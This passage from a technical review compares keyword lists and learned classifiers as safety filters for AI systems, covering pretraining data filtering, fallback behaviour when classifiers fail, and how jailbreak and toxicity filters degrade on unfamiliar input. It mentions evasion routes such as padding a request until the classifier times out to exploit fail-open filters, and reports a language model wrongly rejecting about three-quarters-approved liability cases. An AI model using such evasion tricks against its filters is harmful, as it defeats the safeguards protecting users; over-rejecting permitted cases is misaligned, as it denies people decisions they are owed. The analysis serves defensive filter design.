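| List only in pretraining, list then classifier in annealing | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

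All three filters brought the models down to about chance on the second version of the exam and removed much of their advantage on the first. This is good evidence that the list caught most of the material that mattered for this exam. When the team tried to undo the filtering by training the models further on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant papers, the filtered models still knew less than the unfiltered one. But they answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so the filter offers little protection if a model can search the web.

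Models filtered with the list alone and models filtered with the full cascade scored within a point or two of each other on questions about the forbidden subject. The test had 868 questions in one version and 1,076 in the other, so chance could easily produce gaps of that size. The classifier's benefit was that it kept about half of the annealing documents that the list matched. It may also have helped general ability, but most of that two-point gain comes from LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores rose by eight to ten points when the team briefly trained two of its models on unrelated multiple-choice questions, so a difference of a few points on that test is weak evidence of better general ability.

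The exam is a limited test of the list because the exam questions come from the same collection of papers as the blocklist terms. A dangerous topic that those papers don't cover could get past the list without changing the exam result. Every filtered model also depended on the list, so they all shared its misses. A model trained on data screened by the classifier alone would have shown how much those misses weakened the filtering, but the study didn't include one.

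The team could use a broad list because false positives do little harm in training data. Even the full cascade removed an article on oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant and an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, but other documents replaced them. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, reports surprise that losing about 10% of the data had so little effect on most test scores, and concludes that filtering too little is a more common concern than filtering too much. That reasoning doesn't apply to a chatbot, where each false positive leaves a person's question unanswered and can't be offset by answering a different one.

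### Adding a list to a classifier that reads everything

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment closer to the arrangement in which either filter may block. The team wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data, and compared several ways of finding it. String matching, which took the least compute, scored each document by how densely it mentioned names on a list of hazardous items. The method that took the most compute was to have Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's larger models, judge each document against written rules. A much smaller model that the team had fine-tuned on labelled examples took an amount in between.

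They had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they made some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote answers to harmless chemistry and biology questions, and a version of it without the usual refusals answered questions from the WMDP exam. The team then calculated each method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The list in O'Brien and colleagues' second test has an F1 of 0.61 despite its 98% recall. In the Anthropic comparison, the prompted Claude model scored highest, at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned model at 0.94. Chen and colleagues left out string matching because they had designed it to find only some kinds of harm. That is a fair reason not to rank it against the others, but the list therefore went into the next stage without any published error rate.

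Scanning the full training data with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost too much, so the team used the fine-tuned model instead. They tested that model alone, with the string match as a second way to flag documents, and with the prompted model as a second step. They then trained models on the resulting datasets and compared their performance on weapons knowledge and ordinary science.

Adding the string match did not consistently improve results. Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifier was already catching much of the text that mentioned the listed names. A second check helps only with items that the first one misses, as in the arithmetic above, and a list of hazardous names will mostly match documents that are easy for a good model to classify. The result is evidence against adding this list to this classifier, but a list of, say, recent code words that the classifier has never seen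 might still help.

The prompted model did worse than its test score suggested. With it as a second step, the filter failed to reduce the trained model's knowledge of weapons, which was slightly higher than with no filtering at all. The cascade formula may be partly responsible, since requiring a second step to agree before the pipeline removes a document can only lower recall. Lower recall can't explain a rise above the unfiltered model, though a small rise may be noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that a written prompt captures a subtle definition of harm less well than labelled examples do.

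The synthetic test had another weakness, which favoured the eventual winner. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents, a variant of it wrote the harmful ones, and the same model then judged them. Every document was also an answer to an exam question, and few web pages are so clearly about one topic. An F1 of 0.96 on these documents doesn't validate a filter that will be used on web pages.

The team ultimately used the fine-tuned model alone. At the threshold it chose, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy, with no significant loss on the other tests. The team based its decision on the trained models' performance, since going by F1 and ignoring the cost would have led it to the wrong filter.

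Gaps in a learned model's validation are easy to overlook when its score is high. *DETER* (2026), a study of how to keep medical knowledge out of a language model, acknowledges a similar problem, which resembles verification bias. The same classifier selected the training data and labelled web documents as medical or non-medical for part of the evaluation. If the classifier fails to recognise a branch of medicine, the language model learns that branch and that part of the evaluation misses it. The study also used outside text collections and independent exams, which can expose some of these errors.

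Rathi and Radford tested their own medical filter under conditions closer to actual use. They trained the classifier on a mixture that was about three-quarters academic papers, but tested it only on web documents from the collection they meant to filter, where it reached an F1 of 0.94. The labels came from another Claude model, so the score measures agreement with Claude, and any mistakes the two share count as correct answers. They also found that a poor classifier could still make an effective filter if they lowered its threshold, accepting more false positives to gain recall, and trained the model for long enough. Lowering the threshold helps less in a cascade, because it recovers only harmful items that the list has matched. The operator has to make the list match more items to catch the rest.

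## What happens when the classifier cannot answer

A fallback runs only after the classifier has failed to give a usable verdict, unlike the lists in the cascades described so far, which run before the classifier. On an ordinary day the fallback may handle less than one message in a hundred, so its errors are easy to overlook. They can still make up most of a filter's misses if harmful messages are more likely than harmless ones to reach the fallback.

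### Why the classifier gives no answer

AISIX is a gateway, like LiteLLM, that can have other services screen requests on their way to a language model. Its documentation, *Guardrail Behavior*, lists the ways a screening service can fail to answer. The gateway may be unable to reach the service, or the reply may take too long. The service may reject the call, or slow down a customer who sends too many. Sometimes the gateway can't decode the content, as with a garbled transcript, and has nothing reliable to send. *PolicyGuard* covers two more cases, in which the classifier replies, but with text the program can't parse or a verdict it doesn't recognise.

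Low confidence can trigger a fallback even when the classifier is working. It returns a score near the middle of the scale, and the operator has decided to treat such scores as no answer.

Retrying helps with a dropped connection or a busy server, but much less when the item itself causes the failure. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) describes a project that used language models to turn research papers about pupils' behaviour into test cases. The project retried each failed call to Google's Gemini up to five times before switching to an OpenAI model. Seven of 302 papers still needed the switch, five because the output was cut short, one because Gemini blocked it as recited text, and one because the reply had the wrong format. At a later stage, Gemini's safety filter blocked one of 518 descriptions of types of student. Follow-up tests suggested that the filter may have reacted to a combination of young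 age, disability and severe distress, which a service that screens for self-harm would meet regularly.

### Five ways to respond

The pipeline can fail open, fail closed, hold messages for a human reviewer, fail over to a second copy of the classifier, or fall back to rules. The table compares these options for a one-hour outage at the service in the earlier examples, which receives about 41,667 messages an hour, 42 of them harmful. In this section, we assume the classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and the fallback is a word list with a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

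| Response | Harmful messages released | Harmless messages stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 42 | 0 |
| Fail closed | 0 | 41,625 |
| Hold everything for review | 0, if reviewers make no mistakes | 41,625, until someone reads them |
| Second copy of the classifier | 2 | 416 |
| Word list | 21 | 2,081 |

A second copy of the classifier looks like the best fallback, provided it doesn't fail at the same time as the first. A copy on another server keeps working if the first machine breaks, but probably not if both servers receive a faulty update or a message is so long that either copy would time out.

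Holding everything for review would take 694 hours of reading at a minute per message, so review is realistic only for small volumes or for the few messages the classifier is unsure about. Failing closed stops every harmful message, but it also stops every message from someone asking for help. A chatbot that refuses to answer a person in crisis can also do harm.

A word list that releases whatever it doesn't match fails open for everything its writers didn't anticipate. *AgentGate* (2026), for example, describes a program that decides which AI agent should handle a request. The program escalates requests that contain a listed cue for sensitive content. If the learned model's first stage fails and the request contains no such cue, the program passes it to an available agent, or answers it directly if there is none.

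Bayizere took the opposite course in the project to sort patients' complaints by urgency and removed the keyword fallback. The fallback had missed most of the critical cases, though nobody can now reproduce the figures behind that finding. Complaints that the model can't judge go to manual triage instead. Hand-written terms can still raise a complaint's urgency but never lower it, and the database rejects any record that breaks this rule. The table of terms is empty for now because no clinician has validated a list.

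Before version 0.11.0, the AISIX gateway let a request through by default when it couldn't reach the screening service. It now blocks the request by default. Operators can still choose to fail open, and the gateway then usually records the reason for each bypass, so that they can count the bypasses. According to the documentation, some routes go unscreened without being recorded, so an empty record doesn't prove that the gateway screened everything.

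### Azure completes the request unfiltered

Microsoft's Azure service for OpenAI models fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering. The application receives the usual success code, the model's text and the usual reason for stopping. The only sign that the text wasn't filtered is an error entry with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this entry, but an application that doesn't will show the unfiltered text to the user.

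Microsoft's *Content filtering* described this behaviour in almost the same words in October 2024, and the overview still did in April 2026. Microsoft's June 2026 guide to its guardrails doesn't cover the case.

The design has some merit because Microsoft doesn't know whether a customer runs a recipe assistant or a crisis line, and the error entry lets each customer choose a response. A crisis line can discard the marked answer or run its own check. But only customers who know about the entry and have written code to detect it can make that choice.

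In a January 2025 post on Microsoft Tech Community's *content filter* page, a user reported that the service didn't recognise a Cantonese word for wrist-cutting, so they made a blocklist with a single pattern to catch it. The list blocked prompts that contained the word. But a model's answer that contained the word, and wrongly explained it as clapping, still came back, along with an error entry. According to the post's title, this happened every time. The cause is unknown.

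The blocklist doesn't need a model, but it didn't apply to the answer either, apparently because it runs inside the same filtering service as the classifier. A blocklist can take over from a failed classifier only if it runs somewhere the failure doesn't affect.

The error entry appeared in a field called `content_filter_result`, while a second field called `content_filter_results` was empty. Microsoft's 2024 documentation directs developers to the first field, but the 2026 version directs them to the second. A program written to the newer instructions would have found no error in that response.

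### Amazon's case against fallbacks

Jacob Gabrielson, a senior engineer at AWS, argues in *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* that online services should almost never have fallbacks, by which he means different mechanisms for achieving the same result. The argument has five premises:

1. Fallbacks are hard to test, because engineers have to recreate the failure. To test code for a machine that has run out of memory, they need a machine that runs out at exactly the right moment.
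2. A fallback can fail too, so it improves the odds of success without guaranteeing it.
3. It can make an outage worse by putting sudden load on other parts of the system.
4. It must be worse than the main method in some way, since otherwise the service would use it all the time.
5. It runs so rarely that a bug can stay hidden for months or years. By then, the engineers who wrote the code have probably forgotten how it works.

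Gabrielson illustrates them with an outage at Amazon around 2001. The retail website had begun to show shipping speeds beside its products, sometimes 25 or more on a page. The figures came from a supply-chain database that couldn't keep up with so many requests, so engineers gave each web server a cache, a local store of recent answers. If the cache failed, the server would query the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. Every server then queried the database, which locked up, and the whole website went down. Amazon's warehouses, which depended on the same database, stopped work worldwide.

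Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the shipping speeds. The engineers had built the cache because the database couldn't handle the load, so it made little sense to fall back on the database when the cache failed. A test that disabled one cache wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the database could easily serve one extra machine.

Gabrielson's first remedy is to make the main method more reliable. Others are to let the calling program retry and to send data in advance to the machines that will need it. If a service must have a fallback, Gabrielson recommends running both methods all the time and treating them as equally valid, for example by choosing at random between their answers. Engineers then notice a fault in either method within days.

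*Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a logistics company's system that ruled on disputes over liability for damaged parcels. The system applied hand-written rules and was supposed to pass undecided cases to a language model. According to the documentation, the model handled under 1% of cases. It actually handled none, because an earlier rule approved every undecided case first. When the team connected the model for an experiment, a network setting made every call fail, and the system approved those cases by default. Accuracy on the first test set looked about the same as before. The team found the fault because none of the calls had succeeded.

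It is hard to say how common such faults are. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies 53% of 36 verifiable public AI incidents as silent failures, but public incidents don't include faults that nobody has noticed yet.

### Which premises apply to a word list

AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* recommends that a component keep doing its main job when something it depends on fails, even if it has to use old data or none. For example, a shop can sell a product without showing its shipping speed. Although this seems to favour fallbacks, the guidance also says that they should generally be avoided, and that any path for failures needs testing and should be much simpler than the normal one.

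A shop can follow both pieces of advice, because leaving out a detail is different from finding another way to produce it. Following both is harder for a content filter, because its main job is the check itself and a filter that leaves out the check has failed open.

A word list is simpler than a neural network, and it avoids some of Gabrielson's objections. It is stateless, so its verdict depends only on the message and the list, not on the machine's load or earlier messages. An operator can therefore run it on last month's traffic, and it would give those messages the same verdicts during an outage. The first premise still applies to the switch between the two methods, which engineers can test only by making the classifier fail on purpose.

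Much of the second premise also doesn't apply to a list stored on the machine that handles the messages, because the list doesn't depend on other servers. Storing it there is a version of Gabrielson's advice to send data in advance. But the copy can go out of date, and AWS warns that stored defaults need to be updated regularly and included in the test suite.

The third premise applies in a different form, because a list can overload the reviewers rather than a database. In the example above, the classifier sends them about 456 flagged messages an hour, which is about eight hours of work at a minute each. The list sends about 2,100, or 35 hours of work. If nobody planned for this, reviewers will still face a long queue after the classifier has recovered, with urgent threats waiting in it.

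Anyone who installs a word list as a fallback has already decided that it isn't good enough to be the main filter. Relying on the list for a few minutes while the classifier is unavailable can be a sensible compromise, but the operator needs to know how much worse it is than the classifier.

Even a simple blocklist can fail unnoticed because of a wrong setting. In earlier versions of AISIX, the setting for failing open had no effect on keyword checks, so an operator could have switched it on years ago without consequence. After an upgrade, the same setting makes the keyword check release content that the gateway can't read. The documentation tells operators to review those settings before they upgrade.

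A blocklist takes much less compute to run continuously than most fallbacks, so the operator can run it on every message and record its verdict while acting only on the classifier's. The operator would then notice an empty list file at once, because the list would never match anything. The operator could also count how many of the messages the classifier caught would have got past the list. Choosing between the two verdicts at random would be a mistake. If the classifier catches 95% of harmful messages and the list catches 50%, choosing between them with equal probability would make the filter miss 27.5% of harmful messages instead of 5%.

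### Safety engineers verify the fallback first

Engineers who build aircraft and robots also use fallbacks, but in a different role. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described an arrangement called Simplex, in which a complex controller that performs well but is too complicated to verify fully runs the machine in normal operation, with a simple, verified controller as backup. Separate decision logic monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the machine back to safety.

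Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, apply a similar idea. A learned model ranks possible movements, and a fixed check rejects any that would break the robot's physical limits. The model can't overrule the check. If no movement passes, the robot works through four steps until one succeeds:

1. It brakes.
2. It backs up to a recent position from which it had safe options.
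3. It searches more widely for a new plan.
4. It asks a person to take over by remote control.

Engineers verify the braking manoeuvre in advance for every state the robot is meant to operate in, so it should always be available. This guarantee depends on a sufficiently accurate description of the robot and its surroundings, and doesn't cover sensor blind spots or unexpected loads. Because a robot that avoids collisions by stopping all the time is useless, Zhong and colleagues also require a report of how often the robot reaches each step.

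Content filters usually reverse this order, using an unvalidated list as the fallback for a validated classifier. A filter's nearest equivalent to braking is to block or hold every message. This guarantees 100% recall, so there are no misses to measure, and the disruption it causes is easy to calculate. A word list keeps the service running but gives up that certainty. The comparison with robots is limited because a parked robot is usually safe, while blocking a message may stop someone from asking for help.

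### How the fallback changes the miss rate

The effect of a fallback on misses depends on the share of harmful messages that arrive in fallback mode. Call this share q:

miss rate = (1 − q) × (1 − classifier's recall) + q × (1 − fallback's recall)

The miss rate is the sum of two parts, one for harmful messages that the classifier judges and one for those that the fallback judges. Suppose the classifier is down for seven minutes a day, about 0.5% of the time, and harmful messages arrive evenly. Then q, the share of harmful messages that the fallback judges, is 0.5%. If the classifier's recall is 95% and the fallback's is 50%, the miss rate is 0.995 × 5% + 0.005 × 50%, or 5.2%. If q is 20%, the miss rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%, or 14%. The same formula covers failing open, with a recall of zero in place of the fallback's, and failing closed, with a recall of 100%.

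| q | Fail open | Word list with 50% recall | Fail closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.5% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| 4% | 8.8% | 6.8% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 14.0% | 4.0% |

When q is small, the three responses differ by at most half a percentage point, and an operator would gain more by improving the classifier. The choice of response matters more than most classifier improvements when q is large. Failing closed lowers the miss rate as q rises, because it blocks harmful messages that the classifier would have released, but it also blocks every harmless message for which the classifier gives no answer.

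The service's uptime can be used to calculate q only if the classifier fails equally often on harmful and harmless messages. Suppose the classifier never goes down but times out on very long messages, which make up 0.5% of the day's 1,000,000, so 5,000 messages go to the word list instead. Suppose also that these include 200 of the day's 1,000 harmful messages, because people often put a dangerous request inside a long story. Then q is 20%, even though the classifier answered 99.5% of messages. The filter misses 140 harmful messages, 100 of which went to the word list.

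Several things can raise q in this way. Low confidence tends to do so because the classifier is more likely to be unsure about unusual messages, including disguised harmful ones. A coordinated attack can overload the classifier and raise the share of harmful messages in the same hour. Someone who learns that a filter fails open can deliberately pad a request until the classifier times out. But if most long messages are harmless contracts and novels, q may be lower than the share of traffic in fallback mode.

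The only way to find out is to record which method classified each message and have people label a random sample from fallback mode. In the example, 4% of messages in fallback mode are harmful, compared with 0.1% of all traffic, so a sample of 500 would contain about 20 harmful messages. A sample of the same size from all traffic would usually contain one or none.

That sample would also give the right recall for the fallback. A list that catches 50% of harmful messages in general may do worse on the ones that reach it. If it catches only 20% of those, the miss rate at a q of 20% rises from 14% to 20%. The classifier's recall should likewise come from the messages it answered, which may be easier than average.

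### When the classifier is unsure

A pipeline that switches methods when confidence is low works only if confidence helps distinguish correct decisions from wrong ones. Zha and colleagues tested this on 139 of the carrier's cases. The system's own confidence was "high" for 72 of its 103 correct decisions (70%) and 23 of its 36 wrong ones (64%).

| System's confidence | Correct decisions | Wrong decisions | Share wrong |
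|---|---|---|---|
| High | 72 | 23 | 24% |
| Not high | 31 | 13 | 30% |

If the company had sent the 44 cases without high confidence to a perfect reviewer, it would have corrected 13 of the 36 errors, compared with about 11 if it had picked 44 cases at random. The team concluded that this confidence was no basis for deciding when to call another method.

The confidence score came from hand-written rules and the language model was the fallback, which is the reverse of most content filters. A trained classifier's score may be more informative. In the Twitter study described earlier, posts with high scores were more likely to be hateful. But a classifier can also give a wrong answer with high confidence, especially if it relies on individual words, and then a fallback triggered by low confidence never runs.

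The same study shows that a more sophisticated fallback doesn't necessarily help. When the team let Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model from Anthropic, decide the cases that the rules would have approved by default, accuracy fell on all three test sets. On the 1,462-case set that was not used to write the rules, accuracy fell from 77.3% to 74.4%, and wrongful rejections rose from 59 to 140. Zha and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to reject cases, whereas auditors approved about three-quarters of them.

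Accuracy may be the wrong measure for a high-risk filter, however. Wrongful rejections rose by 81 but total errors by only about 42, so the model must also have correctly rejected about 39 cases that the rules had approved. About two wrongful rejections for each additional correct one would be an excellent rate for a filter that looks for weapons instructions.

Another option is to rely on the model to recognize when to hand over. In *Lost in the Fallback*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested small models that choose from fixed menus, each with fifteen ordinary categories and a fallback called "Other". One model, Intern-Decision, had correctly classified 329 questions in a separate task. It chose correctly for 97.9% of these questions when the right category was on the menu, but for only 23.1% when the researchers removed that category, making "Other" the right answer.

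The result depended heavily on how the instructions defined "Other". The 23.1% test defined it as everything outside the listed categories. Across all 500 questions, the model correctly chose "Other" 22.6% of the time with that definition and 59.4% of the time when the instructions named the categories that "Other" covered. Some other models did much better, and one reached 97.7% on banking questions.

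Xie and colleagues got better results when they used code, rather than the model, to determine when the answer should be "Other". Intern-Decision named a category from the full set, and the code then checked whether that category was among the options offered. The share of questions handled correctly both with and without the right category among the options rose from 21.0% to 65.8%. The equivalent for a content filter is to have the classifier return a score and use a written rule to determine which scores send content to the fallback.

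Bayizere proposes running the classifier twice, once on the original message and once on a copy without capitals or punctuation, and sending the message to a person if the two verdicts differ. This trigger doesn't use the model's confidence, and nobody has built or tested it. It would double the computation and miss any error that the classifier makes both times, including those of a model that has lost its tokenizer and returns the same verdict for every message.

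## How rules and learned classifiers fare when the input changes

A classifier can be confident but wrong, especially on text unlike its training examples. Hand-written rules have a similar weakness because people write them with particular messages in mind. Both problems arise from environment shift, a difference between the items used to build or test a filter and the items it processes in use.

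A surface rule relies on a link between a pattern, such as a word or a colour, and a meaning. Its recall is the share of harmful items that contain the pattern, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that do. The two can change separately. Suppose "shoot" appears in 20% of threats and 0.1% of harmless messages on a general chat service. On a photographers' forum, it might appear in 5% of harmless messages. A rule that flags the word would still catch 20% of threats there, but its false-positive rate would be fifty times as high. If people instead began making threats in another language or with a different spelling, recall would fall and the false-positive rate would stay the same.

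A learned classifier also relies on such links, but it combines many of them and can take the surrounding words into account. This helps only while the links in its training examples still hold.

### Language and subject

A word list needs the right entries for each language, in the forms that people use. In *MuTox*, Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) tested ETOX, a word list that covers 200 languages, on short clips of speech in 30 of them. A speech-recognition program first transcribed the clips. Native speakers had labelled a clip as toxic if it contained profanity, hate speech, sexual language or bullying. The team compared the list with its own learned classifier. In most languages, they set the classifier's threshold to give a precision of 0.3, or to match the list's precision where that was above 0.3.

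| Language | List's precision | List's recall | Classifier's recall on the same transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Polish | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| German | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| English | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Mandarin | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Urdu | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Average of all languages | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.58 |

The list caught none of the toxic clips in Mandarin or Urdu and almost none in Hindi. The paper doesn't explain why. Mandarin is written without spaces between words, which might explain the failure there, but not in Hindi, which has spaces.

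The measured recall in Polish is probably too high. Outside English and Spanish, the team used ETOX to help choose which clips to label. ETOX and a second classifier had both flagged more than 2,000 of the roughly 4,000 Polish clips, while toxic clips that both tools missed could enter only through a random draw. This is verification bias again, and it can only raise the list's measured recall, so it can't explain the zero recall in Urdu.

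The learned classifier transferred better because it starts from a model that represents sentences with similar meanings by similar numbers, whatever their language. A version trained on labelled clips only in English and Spanish caught 85% of the toxic Urdu clips, but its average recall in the other languages was 42%, so labelled examples in each language still helped.

A blocklist's performance depends on the subject of the text as well as its language. ETOX caught more than 80% of profanities but did poorly on hate speech and physical violence. A swear word is offensive almost wherever it appears, but a threat often consists of ordinary words. One example in the labelling instructions is "it would be a shame if something happened to your family", which contains nothing that a list could reasonably block. Good recall on profanity is therefore a poor guide to recall on threats, which are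 among the items a high-risk filter most needs to catch. Subject also affects precision. Adding web pages to the test lowered the precision of the biology blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* from 58% to 44%.

*The Constant in HATE* (2024) compared methods on Reddit comments in six languages, and the word list had the highest recall. It caught 53% of toxic comments, while Perspective, a Google scoring service, and the language model GPT-4 each caught 8%. The list's precision was 0.17, or about five false alarms for every toxic comment caught, against 0.35 for Perspective and 0.08 for GPT-4. An operator could presumably have raised Perspective's recall by lowering its threshold, so the result reflects the settings more than the limits of learned classifiers. Costa-jussà and colleagues made a fairer comparison by holding precision fixed.

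The two studies also had different results for German. The list used on Reddit had notably low precision in German and Dutch, while ETOX had its highest precision in German. ETOX may have done well partly because about a quarter of the German clips were toxic, an unusually high share. Anyone who reuses a multilingual list therefore can't assume it will be strong or weak in the same languages as before.

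Dialects raise the same problem on a smaller scale, since a word can be harmless in one region and a slur in another. The evidence is anecdotal and includes a report that Azure's filter didn't recognise a Cantonese word for wrist-cutting.

### A new platform

The source of a word list can matter more than the choice between a list and a learned classifier. In *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023) tested programs that mark the exact words that make a message toxic. They used two collections, one of comments from a news-commenting platform and one of posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. They trained BERT, an early language model, on one collection and tested it on both. They also built a list from each collection of the words that annotators had often marked as toxic, and tried ready-made lists unrelated to either collection.

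| Method | Posts, trained on posts | Posts, trained on comments | Comments, trained on comments | Comments, trained on posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| List built from the training collection | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Ready-made list | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The figures are F1 scores for toxic messages. The home-made list's score fell the most when the platform changed, because the list reflected the insults of one community. BERT's score fell somewhat less. The ready-made list's score did not fall, since nobody had fitted the list to either platform, and this was enough to put it first on unfamiliar text. But it was far behind BERT on familiar text.

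This is the best evidence that a list can hold up better than a learned model when the input changes, but it has limits. The scores in the table depend on already knowing which messages are toxic. When the programs had to work that out too, the ready-made lists kept only a small lead. Deciding whether to block a message is also a different task from marking words in it, and Schouten and colleagues note that earlier studies found language models better at adapting to new platforms when they judge whole messages. The team also doubted the labels in 41% of the errors it examined on the posts and 24% on the comments.

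### Speech and pictures

A word list can only check a recording through a transcript, so it misses any listed word that the transcription program gets wrong. None of these studies ran a list on both careful human transcripts and automatic ones, which would show how much recall it loses this way. Costa-jussà and colleagues compared two versions of their learned classifier. Average recall was 0.58 for the version that used transcripts and 0.48 for the one that used audio. However, they had picked many of the clips by their wording, so the test probably included few threats that only a tone of voice reveals. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) found that, of four classifiers, only the one that used audio gained both precision and recall on clips that mentioned groups of people.

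The classic surface rule for pictures is to look for skin. *A Novel Nudity Detection Algorithm for Web and Mobile Application Development* (2020) describes the usual method, in which a program checks whether each pixel's colour falls within a fixed range and treats a picture with a large area of skin as possible nudity. The method assumes that people's skin differs mainly in brightness and much less in hue. It is easy to write and takes little computing, but it can't work on black-and-white pictures.

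Even in colour, the link between hue and skin depends on the lighting and the camera. In *SafeVchat*, Xing, Liang and colleagues (2011) tested PicBlock, a commercial filter for pornographic pictures, on screenshots of 1,000 randomly chosen users of Chatroulette, a website that connected strangers by webcam. PicBlock caught 39% of the users who were exposing themselves or otherwise breaking the site's rules on obscenity, and only 25% of its flags were correct. According to the paper, PicBlock usually did well on pictures from websites, but the team didn't measure that.

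On a webcam, skin could look pink, brown, blue or green, depending on the lamp and the glow of the screen. A yellowish sofa or a white wall in warm light could look like skin. Xing and colleagues also list ethnicity among the causes, but they give no error rates by skin tone, so it is unclear from the study whether errors were more common for some skin tones than others. Part of the drop had nothing to do with colour, because PicBlock apparently also analysed the text around a picture, and video chat had none.

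The team's replacement used three colour ranges instead of one, looked for skin in the parts of the picture that moved, and added detectors for faces and upper bodies. Its precision was about 70% over a wide range of recall. The face detectors helped because people who exposed themselves on Chatroulette usually hid their faces. This is another superficial correlation, and it would probably be weaker on a service where people aren't anonymous. These results come from 2011 technology and don't show how a current image classifier would do on the same screenshots.

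### Familiar, unfamiliar and altered prompts

The most detailed comparison for chatbots concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model to ignore its safety rules. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, collected 43,523 different prompts from nine public sources, 55% of them harmful, and tested filters under three conditions:

1. In the familiar condition, they mixed all nine sources and split them at random into training and test prompts.
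2. In the unfamiliar condition, they trained on four sources and tested on the other five.
3. In the altered condition, they changed the spelling of the familiar prompts.

The low-compute filters in the study are learned classifiers, not hand-written rules. They count words and short runs of letters, give more weight to rarer ones, and learn from labelled examples which counts suggest an attack. LightGBM does this with many small decision trees, and the SVM with a weighted sum. The other three models are neural networks that read the words in order. They include the small Mamba-130M and Google's Gemma-2B, which has about fifteen times as many parameters.

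| Filter | F1, familiar | F1, unfamiliar | F1, altered | Milliseconds per prompt | Estimated cost per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (word counts) | 0.964 | 0.424 | 0.910 | 3 | $0.17 |
| LightGBM | 0.968 | 0.412 | 0.948 | 49 | $2.77 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.927 | 24 | $6.80 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.963 | 0.645 | 0.684 | 28 | $7.68 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.974 | 0.795 | 0.687 | 49 | $13.54 |
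| Flagging everything | 0.697 | 0.985 | 0.697 | – | – |

The choice of filter hardly affects accuracy on familiar prompts, and the SVM costs an eightieth as much as Gemma. But the cheaper filters fail on prompts from unfamiliar sources, because a word that never appeared in training adds nothing to the score. Attacks made of new words therefore look harmless, and LightGBM caught only 26% of them.

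Scores on the unfamiliar test can mislead, as the last row shows. The test's prompts are 97% harmful (3,196 harmful and 100 harmless), so a program that flagged everything would outscore every filter in the table. PromptGuard, a ready-made filter from Meta, scored 0.984 by flagging nearly everything, including all 100 harmless prompts. Mamba wrongly flagged 42 of the harmless prompts and LightGBM about 3. If one message in a thousand were harmful, as in the earlier example, a false-positive rate of 42% would mean about 430 false alarms for every harmful message caught. The true rate on ordinary messages could be very different, because all 100 harmless prompts came from one source.

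Flagging everything also narrowly beats DeBERTa and Gemma on altered prompts. Training explains at least part of why LightGBM and Mamba do better. Majhi and colleagues included altered text in Mamba's training. They describe the other filters as trained on ordinary text, yet an appendix gives LightGBM an F1 of only 0.35 on altered prompts when trained on ordinary ones. The paper also lists an altered training set, so LightGBM's 0.948 probably comes from a version trained on that set. If Gemma was trained only on ordinary text, as the description implies, it beat LightGBM by a wide margin when both had the same kind of training.

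Something similar affects the unfamiliar condition. The appendices include results for filters whose training did cover the five supposedly unfamiliar sources.

| Filter and test | Trained without such text | Trained with such text |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, five held-out sources | 0.412 | 0.991 |
| DeBERTa-v3, five held-out sources | 0.645 | 0.969 |
| Gemma-2B, five held-out sources | 0.795 | 0.997 |
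| LightGBM, altered spelling | 0.35 | 0.948 (probably) |

The scores in the right-hand column may be inflated, because the mixed training set must have contained many of the test prompts. Still, the kind of text a filter was trained on affected its score more than the type of filter did. This also casts doubt on Mamba's 0.981, which Majhi and colleagues attribute to the model's grasp of an attacker's intent. They used a single version of Mamba for all three conditions and don't say that its training left out the five sources. Its score is close to those of the filters trained on them.

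### What the shift does to a pipeline

Majhi and colleagues also combined the filters in a cascade called GuardChain. The first stage checks input against hand-written regex (regular expression) patterns. LightGBM scores whatever the patterns don't match, and if the score is near the middle of the scale (between 0.35 and 0.65), Mamba's classification is used instead.

On unfamiliar sources, this arrangement caught 40% of attacks, while Mamba alone caught 97.5%. LightGBM gave most of the missed attacks scores too low to trigger escalation, so they never reached Mamba. The paper reports that LightGBM confidently passed 2,307 attacks, or 72%. That figure seems too high, because the paper also reports that Mamba caught 397 of those attacks, and Mamba received only prompts that LightGBM escalated. At most 1,910 attacks, or 60%, can have passed without escalation. Even with the lower figure, escalation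 failed for most attacks because LightGBM confidently misclassified them.

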